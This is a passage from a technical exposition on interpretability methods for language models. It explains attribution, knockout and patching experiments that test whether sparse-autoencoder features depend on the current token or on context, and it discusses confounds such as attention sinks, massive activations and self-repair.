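To claim that the current token's route is sufficient for a feature, a researcher should leave that route unchanged, alter all the others, and compare the feature's activation with its original value at each position. The comparison should cover many altered texts and include positions where the feature was originally inactive. It also needs a baseline with every route altered, because a feature that stays active there does not depend on anything the altered texts change.

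### Choosing the altered text

Wang and colleagues used three unrelated names in their altered text to remove the repetition. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) instead changed only which name was repeated. After an opening that mentions both Robert and Matthew, "Robert gave a ring to" became "Matthew gave a ring to". Both versions repeat a name, so a head that signals only that some name has appeared twice would have the same output in both. It would seem irrelevant, although it could matter a great deal when the altered text has three unrelated names.

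Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this property deliberately. They gave GPT-2 small the prompt "The organization estimates that", followed by a number and a hyphen, and looked for heads that use the size of the number to predict the next one. When they added noise to the input of head 5.6, the probability that the model continued with a number fell from 88.1% to 82.5%. When they instead used the head's output for a different number, the probability was 88.0%. Head 6.1 gave similar results. Both heads seem to help the model recognise that it has just read a number, whether that number is 12 or 70. Swapping in the output for another number preserves this function, so only the noise experiment measures its effect.

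An altered text can also change two things together. *MIB* looked for the place where Llama 3.1 8B represents the carried one in sums such as 57 + 66, using pairs of sums in which only one requires carrying. Copying states from the last position in the middle layers changed the answer as expected if those states represent the carry, but the tens digit of the answer always changed along with the carry in those pairs. The same method failed completely with randomly chosen sums, where the two vary separately, so the states probably represented the digit.

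The same can happen with "not gas" and "indeed liquid", because the altered text changes the negation, the substance and the set of correct answers at once. The four prompts of the interaction measure separate the effects of negation and substance, but ruling out a response to the answer itself also requires negated phrases with different answers, such as "not a mammal".

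## Measuring how much each source position contributes to a feature

Attribution needs only one ordinary run, whereas path patching needs an altered text and a new run for every route. Attribution splits a feature's pre-activation into a sum with one term for each position that the current position attends to, so it measures how much each position contributes, not just whether it does. The method treats the attention weights as fixed, and this assumption causes most of its disagreements with knockout.

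### One number per source position

Kissane and colleagues call the method direct feature attribution and use it with SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers. At the current position $t$, each head $h$ outputs a weighted average of value vectors, $o_t^h = \sum_j A_{tj}^h v_j^h$. The SAE reads the outputs of all heads in the layer joined end to end, so a feature's encoder direction $w_k$ has one slice $w_k^h$ for each head. The pre-activation is then

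$$z_k = b_k + \sum_h w_k^h \cdot o_t^h = b_k + \sum_j c_j, \qquad c_j = \sum_h A_{tj}^h \,(w_k^h \cdot v_j^h)$$

where $c_j$ is the contribution of position $j$. Adding up over positions instead of heads gives the contribution of each head. Nothing here is approximate, because a head's output is linear in the value vectors once the weights are fixed. For a feature in the residual stream, the sum has a further term for what the position already contained, and the researcher also has to hold the normalisation scale fixed.

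The earlier example of a feature close to its threshold shows the calculation. The head's weights were 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the values projected as 0, 2 and 4, and the stream already held 0.75.

| Source | Calculation | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.6 × 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Current position, through the head | 0.1 × 2 | 0.20 | 9% |
| Current position, already in the stream | none | 0.75 | 35% |
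| Context token | 0.3 × 4 | 1.20 | 56% |

The context token contributes 56% of the pre-activation of 2.15, but zeroing its value removed the entire activation. A token's share of the pre-activation therefore does not measure how much of the activation remains when its value is zeroed.

A position's share of the total can exceed 100% when another position's contribution is negative. If one position contributes 3 and another −1, their shares are 150% and −50%. Researchers who average over many texts often report a fraction of variance, which tends to give more weight to large contributions. Contributions of 3 and 1 are 75% and 25% of the sum, but 90% and 10% of the sum of squares.

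Each contribution is measured for a position, and a position's state may include information from other tokens. In the first layer, it holds only its own token. In a later layer, the state at "Tower" may already include information from "Eiffel". The current position's own contribution may likewise include context that earlier layers moved there, which a mask applied only in later layers would also leave in place. Kissane and colleagues therefore also trace contributions back through earlier attention layers, holding all attention weights and normalisation scales at their original values. Their procedure stops at the MLPs, because an MLP's output is not a linear function of its input.

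### Three features that look back

The three features that Kissane and colleagues studied most closely come from the second layer of a small two-layer model. One activates when the current token was followed by "board" earlier in the text, suggesting that "board" should come next again. After "chalkboard", for example, it activates at the next "chalk". Another activates in questions that begin with "Which", and the third in texts about pets.

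The researchers applied attribution over 10 million tokens and measured how much of the variance came from the source tokens they expected.

| Feature | Source tokens counted | All activations | Strong activations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "board" comes next | "board" | more than half | over 99.9% (above 5) |
| Question with "Which" | "Which" | more than half | over 95% (above 2) |
| Text about pets | "dog", "pet", "canine" and similar | more than half | over 90% (above 2) |

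A single induction head accounted for 94% of the variance of the "board" feature. Several heads contributed to the "Which" feature, and three of them accounted for more than 10% each. Weak activations were less specific in all three cases.

The "board" feature has the best causal support. When the researchers removed it, 82% of the total increase in prediction loss came from places where "board" was the correct next token. They then changed the text to find out what activates the feature. In "In the classroom, the student ran her fingernails on a chalk", the model confidently predicts "board", but the feature is inactive. It becomes active when the sentence mentions a chalkboard earlier on. The current token is "chalk" both times, so the feature depends on earlier context. In a sequence of random tokens repeated once, it activated only where "board" was due to come next, which rules out a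 general feature for repetition.

For the other two features, the paper calculates from the weights that they raise the scores of question marks and of words about pets. This fits the proposed meanings but only describes the features' effect on the output, so the claim about what activates them depends on attribution and on the texts where they are active. Replacing "Which" with another word would test that claim directly. If attribution is right, the feature should lose nearly all of its strong activations.

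The three also depend on context in different ways. The researchers checked the "Which" feature with a rule that depends only on whether "Which" appeared recently, not on the current token. If the rule is right, the feature is neither lexical nor compositional, because one context token is enough to activate it. The "board" feature is compositional, since the current token has to match the one that came before "board". Yet attribution assigns almost all of the feature's strong activations to "board" and almost nothing to "chalk", because the current token determines where the head attends, which attribution treats as fixed.

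Source attribution can miss differences in the context that attention heads need, as it would for two induction heads in GPT-2 small. Suppose a text contains A B C and later A B, so that C should follow. Kissane and colleagues replaced the earlier A with a random token and measured the attention to C. It fell from 0.55 to 0.05 in head 5.1 but was still 0.43 in head 5.5, so head 5.1 needs both A and B to match, while head 5.5 mostly needs only B. A feature that copies C through either head would have C as its main source, so source attribution would not reveal this difference.

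A feature of attention outputs may not depend on context, because a head can attend to its own position. When Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features most closely tied to each head in GPT-2 small, they found many single-token features in the first four layers. The six features most closely tied to one first-layer head all concerned the word "of". Splitting their pre-activations by source position would show whether they respond to "of" at the current position or at an earlier one.

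### What the features added to the indirect-object circuit

Attention-output SAEs for GPT-2 small also helped explain the position signal that heads at the second "John" pass on in the indirect-object task. Kissane and colleagues split the attention output of layer 5, which includes head 5.5, into features and set them to zero one at a time. Hundreds of features were active at the second "John" in at least one sentence, but only three lowered the score difference between the names by more than 0.2 on average when zeroed. All three respond to repeated tokens. Two seem to require that the token's first occurrence came before "and", and the third that it came after.

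The researchers then tested this without the SAEs. At the second "John", they replaced the outputs of the two layers that contain induction heads with outputs from other texts. They then measured how much of the score difference was preserved, where 0% is the result of setting those outputs to zero. A text with different names, extra words at the start and extra words between the two occurrences of the repeated name preserved 93%, as long as that name stayed on the same side of "and". A text that changed only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%. Across six replacements for "and", the figure ranged from 29% for "including" to 68% for "plus". The signal therefore depends heavily on the conjunction, though words with a similar function seem to work in part.

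A feature of this kind depends on the current name, its earlier occurrence and a word beside that occurrence. An attention pattern would show only that an induction head is active, not which side of "and" the name was on. The approach did not extend to the whole circuit because the SAEs for the first layer and last five layers reconstructed the attention outputs too poorly for this task.

### Separating the weights from the prompt

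Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, extended attribution through MLPs. They replaced each MLP with a transcoder, a wider network trained to produce the same output from the same input with only a few active features. Suppose feature $i$ in an early transcoder has activation $f_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, and feature $k$ in a later one has encoder direction $w_k$. At the same position, the direct contribution of $i$ to $k$ is

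$$f_i(x_t)\,(d_i \cdot w_k)$$

The activation $f_i$ changes with the prompt, but the product $d_i \cdot w_k$ depends only on the weights, so it describes the connection for every input. An ordinary MLP does not allow this separation, because the effect of one input on the output depends on all the other inputs.

Dunefsky and colleagues relate the part that depends only on the weights to the vocabulary by applying the earlier embedding test to $w_k$, and they call the result a de-embedding. For one first-layer feature in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are mostly endings of Polish surnames.

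The embedding test misses tokens that the model has recoded, but researchers can use transcoders to trace some of them back to the vocabulary step by step, even when the later feature matches no embedding. For example, one feature in layer 6 (counting from zero) had some of its strongest first-layer connections with two features whose de-embeddings were variants of the semicolon. These connections show only possible causes, because a strong connection adds nothing when the earlier feature is inactive, and the products leave out the later feature's bias.

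Context arrives through attention heads. If $W_{OV}^h$ is the matrix that combines a head's value and output maps, position $j$ contributes

$$A_{tj}^h \,\big((W_{OV}^h)^{\top} w_k\big) \cdot x_j^{\ell-1}$$

to feature $k$, where $\ell$ is the head's layer. The expression in the large brackets is again a fixed direction, and its de-embedding lists the tokens that would activate the feature if the head attended to them. Whether the head does attend to them depends on the prompt.

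Dunefsky and colleagues tested the method by explaining features without reading any text that activated them. One layer-8 feature in GPT-2 small had an activation of 11.91 at token 37 of a passage. The main contributions from token 37 itself came through semicolon features. Attention heads carried contributions from a year at position 36, a surname at position 35 and an opening bracket at position 31. The researchers guessed that the feature responds to semicolons between academic citations, and the passage did contain "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

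The guess was very specific and separated the current token (the semicolon) from the context (the citation), but it doesn't show that the feature depends on all of these parts. The semicolon might be enough without the surname, or any bracket with a year might be enough. Running the model on the semicolon alone and on a few edited citations would settle this.

Dunefsky and colleagues kept the current token constant by giving GPT-2 small all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17", where the next number should be larger than YY. Every prompt ends in "17", so any variation in a feature at that position must come from the context. For the layer-10 MLP features that varied most, the variation came from two-digit numbers through head 9.1. Ranking tokens by the fixed weights through the same head also placed two-digit numbers near the top, although they make up only 100 of more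 than 50,000 tokens.

Transcoders also seem to learn fewer single-token features than SAEs do. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features from one layer of Pythia-410M (2023), without knowing which were which. Six of the 41 interpretable transcoder features appeared to respond to one token in any context, compared with 16 of the 38 interpretable SAE features. The samples are small, and the judgements came from reading text, but the difference resembles the one between ordinary and tokenized SAEs.

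### Why a head attended where it did

Holding attention weights fixed leaves out how the head finds "board", which is the most important step in that example. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, an informal update from Anthropic, report that features of attention outputs did not help them answer this question. They mention multiple-choice questions, where the model has to attend to one of the options and all the interesting logic is in that choice.

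Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed the problem by attributing the attention scores themselves. Before the softmax, a score is the product of a query and a key, and both are linear in the residual stream. If an SAE rewrites each state as a sum of features with activations $f$ and directions $d$, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

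$$s_{tj} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_{m,n} f_m(x_t)\, f_n(x_j)\, \big(d_m^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_n\big)$$

Here $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key maps, and $d_k$, written without an arrow to any feature, is the length of a key, as before. Each term pairs one feature at the current position with one at the source. Further terms account for biases and the SAE's reconstruction error. Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions. They also calculate how much each head contributes to the connection between two features, to identify which heads' scores to explain.

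Kissane and colleagues had already made a similar calculation for one route in the indirect-object circuit. Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variance in that route's contribution to the name mover's attention scores. The signal lowered attention to the name after "and" when that was the repeated name, and raised it when the repeated name came before "and". The S-inhibition heads therefore sometimes increase the name mover's attention to the right answer as well as reducing its attention to the wrong one.

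Kamath and colleagues applied their method to Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024), which completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Attribution with fixed attention had traced the answer to the earlier "Sally", which is correct but explains little. The QK attributions showed that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the feature for names of aunts and uncles at "Sally", and only when calculating those heads' attention scores, the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for an aunt.

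The clearest example of context dependence is the question "The color of a banana is yellow?", which the model answers with "Yes". It answers "No" when "yellow" is replaced with "red". A feature for plausible properties is active in the first prompt, and a feature for statements that don't fit together is active in the second. Both receive strong inputs from broadly similar features at "banana", so a list of source tokens would look much the same for the two prompts. But different heads carry the information, with one group attending to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer to "No".

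The attention score therefore combines the current token with the context. The value from "banana" carries little information about whether the colour is right, and the match between query and key determines which head delivers it.

QK attributions explain a head's attention scores, but the softmax makes the weight on each position depend on the scores of the other positions too. Suppose a pair of features adds 3 to the score of one position, and there is only one other position. If the two scores were equal before, the weight rises from 50% to 95%. If the position was already ahead by 3, its weight rises only from 95% to 99.8%. To explain why a head attended to one token, a researcher may also need to know why it ignored the rest, and Kamath and colleagues have to look for such inhibitory effects by hand. In models that rotate queries and keys, the scores also depend on position in a way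 that no residual-stream feature represents. Their examples are single prompts chosen for study, so they show that these mechanisms exist but not how common they are.

### Value zeroing and grammatical agreement

Value zeroing measures contributions by intervention. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* removes the value vector of one token $j$ in all heads of a layer, lets the rest of the layer run, and compares the resulting state $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$ at position $i$ with the original state $\tilde{x}_i$:

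$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\!\big(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j},\, \tilde{x}_i\big)$$

Repeating this for every token gives a score for each source position. For a feature read directly from that layer's attention output, zeroing the value vector of $j$ lowers the pre-activation by exactly $c_j$, so value zeroing and direct feature attribution agree. The score $C_{ij}$ also includes the MLP's response.

The paper tested the method on grammatical agreement, where one word determines the right answer. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", the model has to choose "do" over "does" because "pictures" is plural. The data contained 4,276 such sentences, half of them for testing. The main model, BERT (2018), got 96% right without further training. The masked position holds the same token in every sentence, so a correct choice must depend on the context.

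In every layer, value zeroing assigned a larger share of its total score to the decisive word than the other methods did. Raw attention weights did worse than random numbers. A method that included attention and the residual connection but not the MLP suggested that BERT hardly used the decisive word. Adding up contributions only as far as the attention output can therefore misrepresent the state after the MLP, much as it would for the "natural gas" feature whose pre-activation came mostly from MLPs.

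Agreement with grammar is a reasonable test, but it assumes the model solves the task as a linguist would. The cosine also measures change in the whole state, so a large change at the masked position may have nothing to do with singular and plural. To study a feature, a researcher can keep the same intervention but record the feature's pre-activation instead of the cosine.

### When attribution and knockout disagree

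Masking an edge changes the other weights in the row, while attribution leaves them alone. For a single head, let $S$ be the sum of all contributions and $m$ the weight on position $j$. Masking that position lowers the head's contribution to the feature by

$$S - \frac{S - c_j}{1-m} = \frac{c_j - mS}{1-m}$$

In the example above, $c_j$ is 1.2, $m$ is 0.3 and $S$ is 1.4, so the drop is 1.11, compared with 1.20 from attribution. The drop is zero when $c_j = mS$, meaning the position contributes in proportion to the attention it gets.

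A pets feature could easily produce this result. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over ten words about pets, each with a projected value of 3. Each word then contributes 0.3, or 10% of the total. Masking any one word leaves the total unchanged because its attention shifts to the other nine, although masking all ten would remove the information. The attribution and knockout results are both correct, since each word supplied a tenth of the total but the feature doesn't need any particular one.

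Conversely, a context token can suppress a feature without passing anything to it. A token with a projected value of zero has no attribution, but if it receives half of the head's attention, it halves the contribution of every other position. Masking it would double the head's contribution to the feature, which a list of contributions would not show.

Disagreement can also come from layers other than the one under study. In the "board" example, the token before "board" contributes almost nothing directly. But if a researcher stops "board" from attending to it in the first layer, the induction head in the second layer may no longer attend to "board", and the feature would disappear. Conversely, later heads may compensate for a knockout. To stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from repeating "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on between 3% and 10% of all heads. They needed fewer than half as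 many when they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads. They suspect that, without freezing, later heads start attending to the name when earlier ones stop. Knocking out only the heads with the highest attribution could therefore have little effect, even if those heads supplied most of the signal in the original run.

Attribution explains how a feature's pre-activation arose in a particular run, given where the heads attended. Knockout measures what remains of it when a position cannot read certain others. Testing whether a feature is lexical requires knocking out all of the context, from the first layer on. Attribution is more useful for choosing which context tokens to replace afterwards, and QK attributions can add tokens that matter only because they direct attention.

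## Why a surviving or vanishing feature can mislead

A knockout removes the context, but it also shifts attention to other positions, changes the norm of the hidden state and may give the SAE an input unlike its training data. Any of these side effects can switch a feature on or off. A feature can also survive because later components compensate for the missing context, or because either the token or the context alone is enough to activate it.

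### Cutting off an attention sink

In Llama and other widely used models, the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads, as Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies. The first-plus-current mask leaves this token visible but cuts off other sinks that the survey lists for decoder-only models, including delimiters and words with little meaning.

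Whether this matters depends on what the sink contributes. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds in vision transformers, which split an image into patches and treat each as a token. A null sink has a value vector close to zero, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. A broadcast sink has a value vector of ordinary length, and heads use it to add nearly the same vector to many positions. The researchers changed either the sink's value or the attention it receives, and measured how much the patches' final states changed.

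| Intervention | Null sink | Broadcast sink |
|---|---|---|
| Set the sink's value to zero | little change | large change |
| Use a sink value from another image, or the head's average sink value | little change | fairly small change |
| Use the value of an ordinary token | large change | large change |
| Remove the attention to the sink | large change | large change |

Masking attention to a null sink disrupts a head's output even though the sink holds no information. Suppose a head gives a null sink 90% of its attention. Masking the sink makes the remaining weights grow tenfold, so a head that added almost nothing now adds ten times its usual output, which could easily push a feature above or below its threshold. Setting the sink's value to zero instead leaves the output unchanged. If a feature changes when a researcher masks a position but not when they zero its value, the cause is probably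 the redistributed attention rather than the loss of that position's content.

Broadcast sinks can cause the opposite mistake. A feature may depend on the vector that the sink adds to every position, much as it would on a bias term, and disappear when a mask removes that vector. But a sink value from another image worked almost as well as the original, so most of what the model needed from the sink was the same for every image. With text, a researcher can test for this by copying in the sink's value from an unrelated passage. If the feature comes back, it depended on something from that position but not on the content of this context.

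Fesser and colleagues did not study language models or single features. Which positions act as sinks also depends on the architecture. When they trained a vision transformer with gates that can turn heads off, null sinks disappeared, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. A mask designed to spare one model's sinks may therefore be wrong for another model.

A mask can also cut off a sink unintentionally, as may have happened in *Back to the Question* (Huynh, Cohen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025), a vision-language model, questions about one image together with five irrelevant images. Blocking attention from the text to the irrelevant images in layers 9 to 17 corrected 47% of the answers that those images had made wrong, and made only 5% of the right answers wrong. Another mask, which stopped every image from attending to anything before it, corrected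 10% of the wrong answers and made 57% of the right answers wrong.

That second mask cut the image tokens off from the system prompt and the first position as well as from the other images. Huynh and colleagues identify the first position as the attention sink. The model had answered the 57% correctly when it saw only the relevant image, so it can't have needed the other images for them. Losing the sink is a plausible cause of the damage, but the researchers did not test this. Repeating the experiment with the first position left visible would test it.

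An edit can also disturb what a head reads without changing how much attention it gives to the context. Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, did this with models that look for a shape from one image in a second image. A small set of heads (32 in Qwen3-VL-8B and 16 in InternVL3.5-8B) lets tokens of the second image attend to the first. Zhang kept each head's total attention to the first image constant but spread it evenly or shuffled it. Accuracy fell by 15 to 32 percentage points on matching shapes and on finding the same point in two photographs. The same kinds of edit to random heads, or to heads with similar attention, lowered accuracy by at most 7 points.

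Because the total stayed the same, the drop can't be explained by the other attention weights growing. Shuffling a feature's attention over the context tokens in the same way would show whether the feature depends on particular tokens, but not whether it depends on context at all. For example, a feature for texts about pets might survive any shuffle because most of the words it could attend to are about pets.

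### A token moved to the first position

Sinks often occur with massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions of the state at a few positions. Massive activations are a particular problem for isolated-token runs. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Llama 3.2 1B (2024) on sequences of five random tokens without a start-of-text token. In one sequence, the first token, the Czech word "stejně", developed massive activations, and the other four tokens did not.

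The paper traced these values to the MLP in the second layer. In the first token's input to that MLP, one of the 2,048 dimensions had a value of 8.8, while the rest were below 2 in size. The paper identifies this dimension as the switch for massive activations. The tokens were random, so the cause is probably the first token's position rather than the word itself.

If "gas" is run alone without the start-of-text token, a feature there could therefore disappear only because the token's position has changed, which would make the feature look as if it needs context.

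Adding the start-of-text token solves the problem only if massive activations are confined to the first position. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured how much of the variance in middle-layer states lies along a single direction because of massive activations. In Llama 3.1 8B (2024), the share fell from 97% to 3% when they left out the first position. In Qwen 2.5 7B (2024), it remained at 99.7% even without the first position, so other positions must have massive activations too. A token in such a model might have a massive activation in the full text but not in the isolated run, or the reverse. Comparing the length of the token's state vector in the two runs would reveal this.

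Massive activations also affect which features are active in an SAE. In the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, between 38 and 106 features per SAE, or about 1%, together reconstructed the dominant direction. In Llama, these features are active almost only at the start-of-text token. The TopK SAEs in the study kept 64 features at each position. If a token has a massive activation, features that reconstruct it may take many of those 64 places, and a feature for "gas" could lose its place even if its pre-activation had not changed. Delisle and Tan did not run isolated tokens, so this is a prediction from their results. Recording the pre-activation and the feature's rank would test it.

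### States unlike the SAE's training data

Removing context usually changes the length of the residual stream, and this affects features through normalisation. Suppose the current token contributes a vector of length 3 to the state and the context contributes a vector of length 4 at right angles to it. The state has length

$$\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$$

If the full state has length 5 and the token's part has length 3, normalising the state to length 1 scales the token's part to 0.6. Without the context, only the token's part remains, and it is scaled to 1.0. An MLP neuron that activates when the state's component in the token's direction exceeds 0.8 would be inactive in the full text and active without the context, and so would a later feature that depends on that neuron.

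In this example, the context suppresses the neuron only by making the state longer. Any other context that contributed a vector of length 4 at right angles would do the same, whatever it was about. A researcher can detect this by repeating the run with the normalisation scale held at its value from the full text. If the neuron then stays inactive, the change in length was responsible.

An SAE's encoder outputs feature activations for any vector, even random noise. One safeguard is to measure how well the SAE reconstructs the state after the intervention. If the reconstruction error is much larger than on ordinary text, the features describe the state poorly, and the presence or absence of any one of them means little.

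The usual measure of reconstruction can hide the problem, however. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. If $w_1$ is the share of variance along that direction and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside the dominant direction}}{\text{unexplained share overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

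With $w_1$ at 97%, the error outside the dominant direction is about 33 times the reported error. Researchers should therefore leave out the dominant direction when they compare reconstruction before and after removing the context.

Zhang used a simpler check, which was to record the length of the residual stream after each knockout. Zhang then reported the results again using only the cases where that length stayed within the normal range. This check detects extreme states but misses states of normal length that point in an unusual direction, so it works best together with the reconstruction error.

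### Later components that make up for the loss

Even when the edited state is normal, the edit may change how later parts of the network behave. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named this the Hydra effect. When they removed one attention layer from a 7-billion-parameter model, a later attention layer often compensated. They also found that late MLPs normally lower the score of the most likely token, but lower it less when removing an earlier layer has already lowered it. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout is not needed to produce this behaviour.

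Wang and colleagues removed all three name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, from GPT-2 small. The score difference between the names fell by only about 5%, because other heads took over the task. From this result alone, the name movers would seem almost irrelevant.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads in several model families, on general text instead of a single task. Later components usually restored only part of the head's contribution, but the amount varied widely between prompts and on some prompts exceeded what had been lost. Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms. Removing a head can shorten the final state, so the last normalisation step enlarges what remains. This enlargement restored up to 30% of the head's direct effect. Small sets of MLP neurons that normally counteract the head's output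 also do so less when that output is missing.

These figures concern the model's predictions, but the second mechanism could also affect a feature. In this invented example, a feature has a threshold of 1.0, and an MLP partly cancels the feature's direction whenever context has strengthened it.

| Run | Current token | Context | MLP | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 1.2 | 1.5 | −0.7 | 2.0 |
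| Context cut, MLP recomputed | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Context cut, MLP frozen | 1.2 | 0 | −0.7 | 0.5 |

If the MLP recomputes, the feature keeps 60% of its activation. If the researcher freezes the MLP at its output from the full text, the feature turns off. The run with recomputation tests whether the token can activate the feature by itself, which is the question for a lexical feature. The frozen run shows how much the feature depended on context in this text. Reporting only the run with recomputation would hide that the token's contribution was too small to keep the feature active when the MLP's frozen output lowered the feature's activation.

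Compensation is a greater problem when a knockout is incomplete. If a mask blocks all the context in every layer, later components at the current position can't restore information that came from it. But if a researcher blocks only one head or one earlier token, another head may start attending to the same context, as Kamath and colleagues suspect happened in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Several heads may also have carried the same information from the start, so nothing needs to adjust when one is removed. Khan and colleagues found that no single head mattered much for the mistake of following an option's name. On questions from the two groups they had not used to select heads, the error rate was 75.0%. Replacing the outputs of the ten most influential heads with averages lowered it to 66.9%, while blocking the edges from the markers to the names in four layers lowered it to 19.4%. In a separate test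 on all the questions, blocking those edges had an effect of 41.2 points in layer 16 alone and 51.9 points in layers 16 to 19 together.

The researchers conclude that the model reads the name redundantly across several layers. But they let all later layers recompute after removing heads, so compensation by other heads could produce the same results. Repeating the removals with the other heads frozen at their original outputs would distinguish the two explanations. If the effect grew, the other heads had been compensating, whereas if it stayed small, they had already been carrying the name.

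### What the replacement leaves in place

When researchers overwrite the context instead of masking it, the result depends on the replacement. An average state, for example, retains whatever the averaged texts have in common. Suppose a feature responds to English text and is active at "table" in an English paragraph. The token contributes 0.4 to the feature's pre-activation, the context contributes 1.6, and the threshold for activation is 1.0.

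If the researcher averages over English texts, the average state will also indicate English. It might contribute 1.5, which leaves a pre-activation of 1.9. The feature keeps 95% of its activation and looks lexical, although the word "table" alone would not activate it. An average over texts in many languages might contribute only 0.3, and the feature would turn off. Averaging over English texts tests only whether this English context differs from other English contexts.

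The choice of texts to average over can determine the result for features that respond to a language, a topic or a format. It hardly matters for features that depend on something rare, such as the word "chalkboard" earlier in the text, because almost any average will lack it. It is safest to average over texts in which the feature is mostly inactive and to check that the average state does not itself activate the feature.

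Sometimes the choice of replacement value makes little difference. When Khan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the ten heads with zeros instead of averages, the error rate was 65.0%, close to the 66.9% with averages. Accuracy on the ordinary questions was also similar, at 86.6% with zeros and 87.5% with averages. But each head's output is a small part of the residual stream. Replacing the full state at every context position is a much larger change, so zeros and averages may not give similar results there.

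Fesser and colleagues found that a zero value disrupted broadcast sinks, while a value from another image mostly did not. Their results show how to interpret a feature that survives one replacement but not another. If the feature vanishes when the context states are zero but survives with states from several unrelated texts, it probably needs ordinary input at those positions, not this particular context. If it survives with averaged states but vanishes with states from one donor text, that text may contain something that suppresses it. The result is clear only if the feature responds the same way to several donors and to an average.

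Replacing a state with a random vector can also cause effects unrelated to the information at that position. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) replaced the state at one of four positions in a sentence with a random vector of the same length and measured the change in the score difference between two names. It did this at two points in the training of a 160-million-parameter model. Replacing the state at the first mention of the repeated name raised the difference both times. Replacing it at the other name, or at the word after the first mention, lowered the difference both times. The effect changed direction between the two training points only at the second mention of the repeated name.

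Every position therefore mattered in some sense, including one chosen only for its place in the sentence. Overwriting only the second mention could have shown that the state there affects the answer, but not that its role was special. For the same reason, if overwriting "not" turns off a feature at "gas", the researcher should also overwrite an unrelated word nearby.

### Two cues and four runs

None of these precautions helps with redundancy, because removing the context tests only one of the two possible cues. To separate the cues, a researcher also needs to vary the token. In the simplest design, they either keep the current token or swap it for one that does not normally activate the feature, and either keep the context or cut it off, which gives four runs. The table shows the expected activations for four idealised features that all start at 5.

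| Feature | Token kept, context kept | Token kept, context cut | Token swapped, context kept | Token swapped, context cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical: needs the token | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Contextual: needs the context | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Conjunction: needs both | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either cue is enough | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The usual knockout compares only the first two columns. A lexical feature and a feature for which either cue is enough both give 5 and 5, while a contextual feature and a conjunction both give 5 and 0. Removing the context therefore cannot distinguish the features within either pair.

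Swapping the token separates features that cutting the context does not. The lexical feature turns off, while the feature that accepts either cue stays on because the context is still there. Likewise, the contextual feature stays on, while the conjunction turns off. Both tests are needed, because swapping the token alone would take both the lexical feature and the conjunction from 5 to 0.

The first three runs distinguish these four features, but the last run, which removes both cues, is still necessary. Without it, a feature that is active on nearly everything would look as if either cue were enough to activate it, because it would give 5 in every run. The last run also tests whether the intervention itself activates the feature, since the feature should be inactive when both cues are gone.

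Khan and colleagues' experiments happen to include such a design, with names and descriptions as the two cues. They tested 951 questions in which the names and descriptions agreed. To remove the influence of the names, they blocked the edges from each option's marker to its name in all 28 layers. To remove the descriptions, they deleted them from the input. The table gives the share of correct answers.

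| Version of the model | Both cues | Names blocked | Descriptions deleted | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 69.9% | 68.5% | 69.6% | 17.0% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.4% | 86.3% | 83.8% | 12.7% |
| Fine-tuned with randomised names | 87.5% | 85.8% | 83.0% | 10.5% |

This pattern occurs when either of two cues is enough on its own. Removing one changes accuracy by less than five points, but removing both destroys it. A researcher who had blocked only the names would have concluded that the fine-tuned model does not use them, although it depends on them completely when the descriptions are missing.

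In the last column, all three versions did worse than random guessing, which would be right about 25% of the time given the number of options in each question. Without either cue, the model may still choose some options more often because of their position, or the combined intervention may itself impair the model. Either effect would change the baseline but could hardly explain a drop of more than 50 points.

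Real features rarely match the idealised rows. A feature might give 5, 2, 1 and 0, meaning that both cues contribute but the token contributes more. The pattern can also vary between positions. The feature for French text described earlier would give 5, 5, 5 and 0 at "bonjour" but 5, 0, 5 and 0 at "table". The average is 5, 2.5, 5 and 0, which describes neither position. Researchers should therefore classify each position first, then report how often each pattern occurs.

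The choice of the new token matters too. If the researcher replaces "gas" with "vapour", a lexical feature for gases may stay active and look contextual. If they choose a token that does not fit the sentence, the mismatch itself may change the state. Using several replacements, some related to the original and some not, reduces both risks. The new token also has a different query, so it may attend to different parts of the context. A feature may therefore turn off even though it responds only to content from the context, because the original token was needed to find that content.

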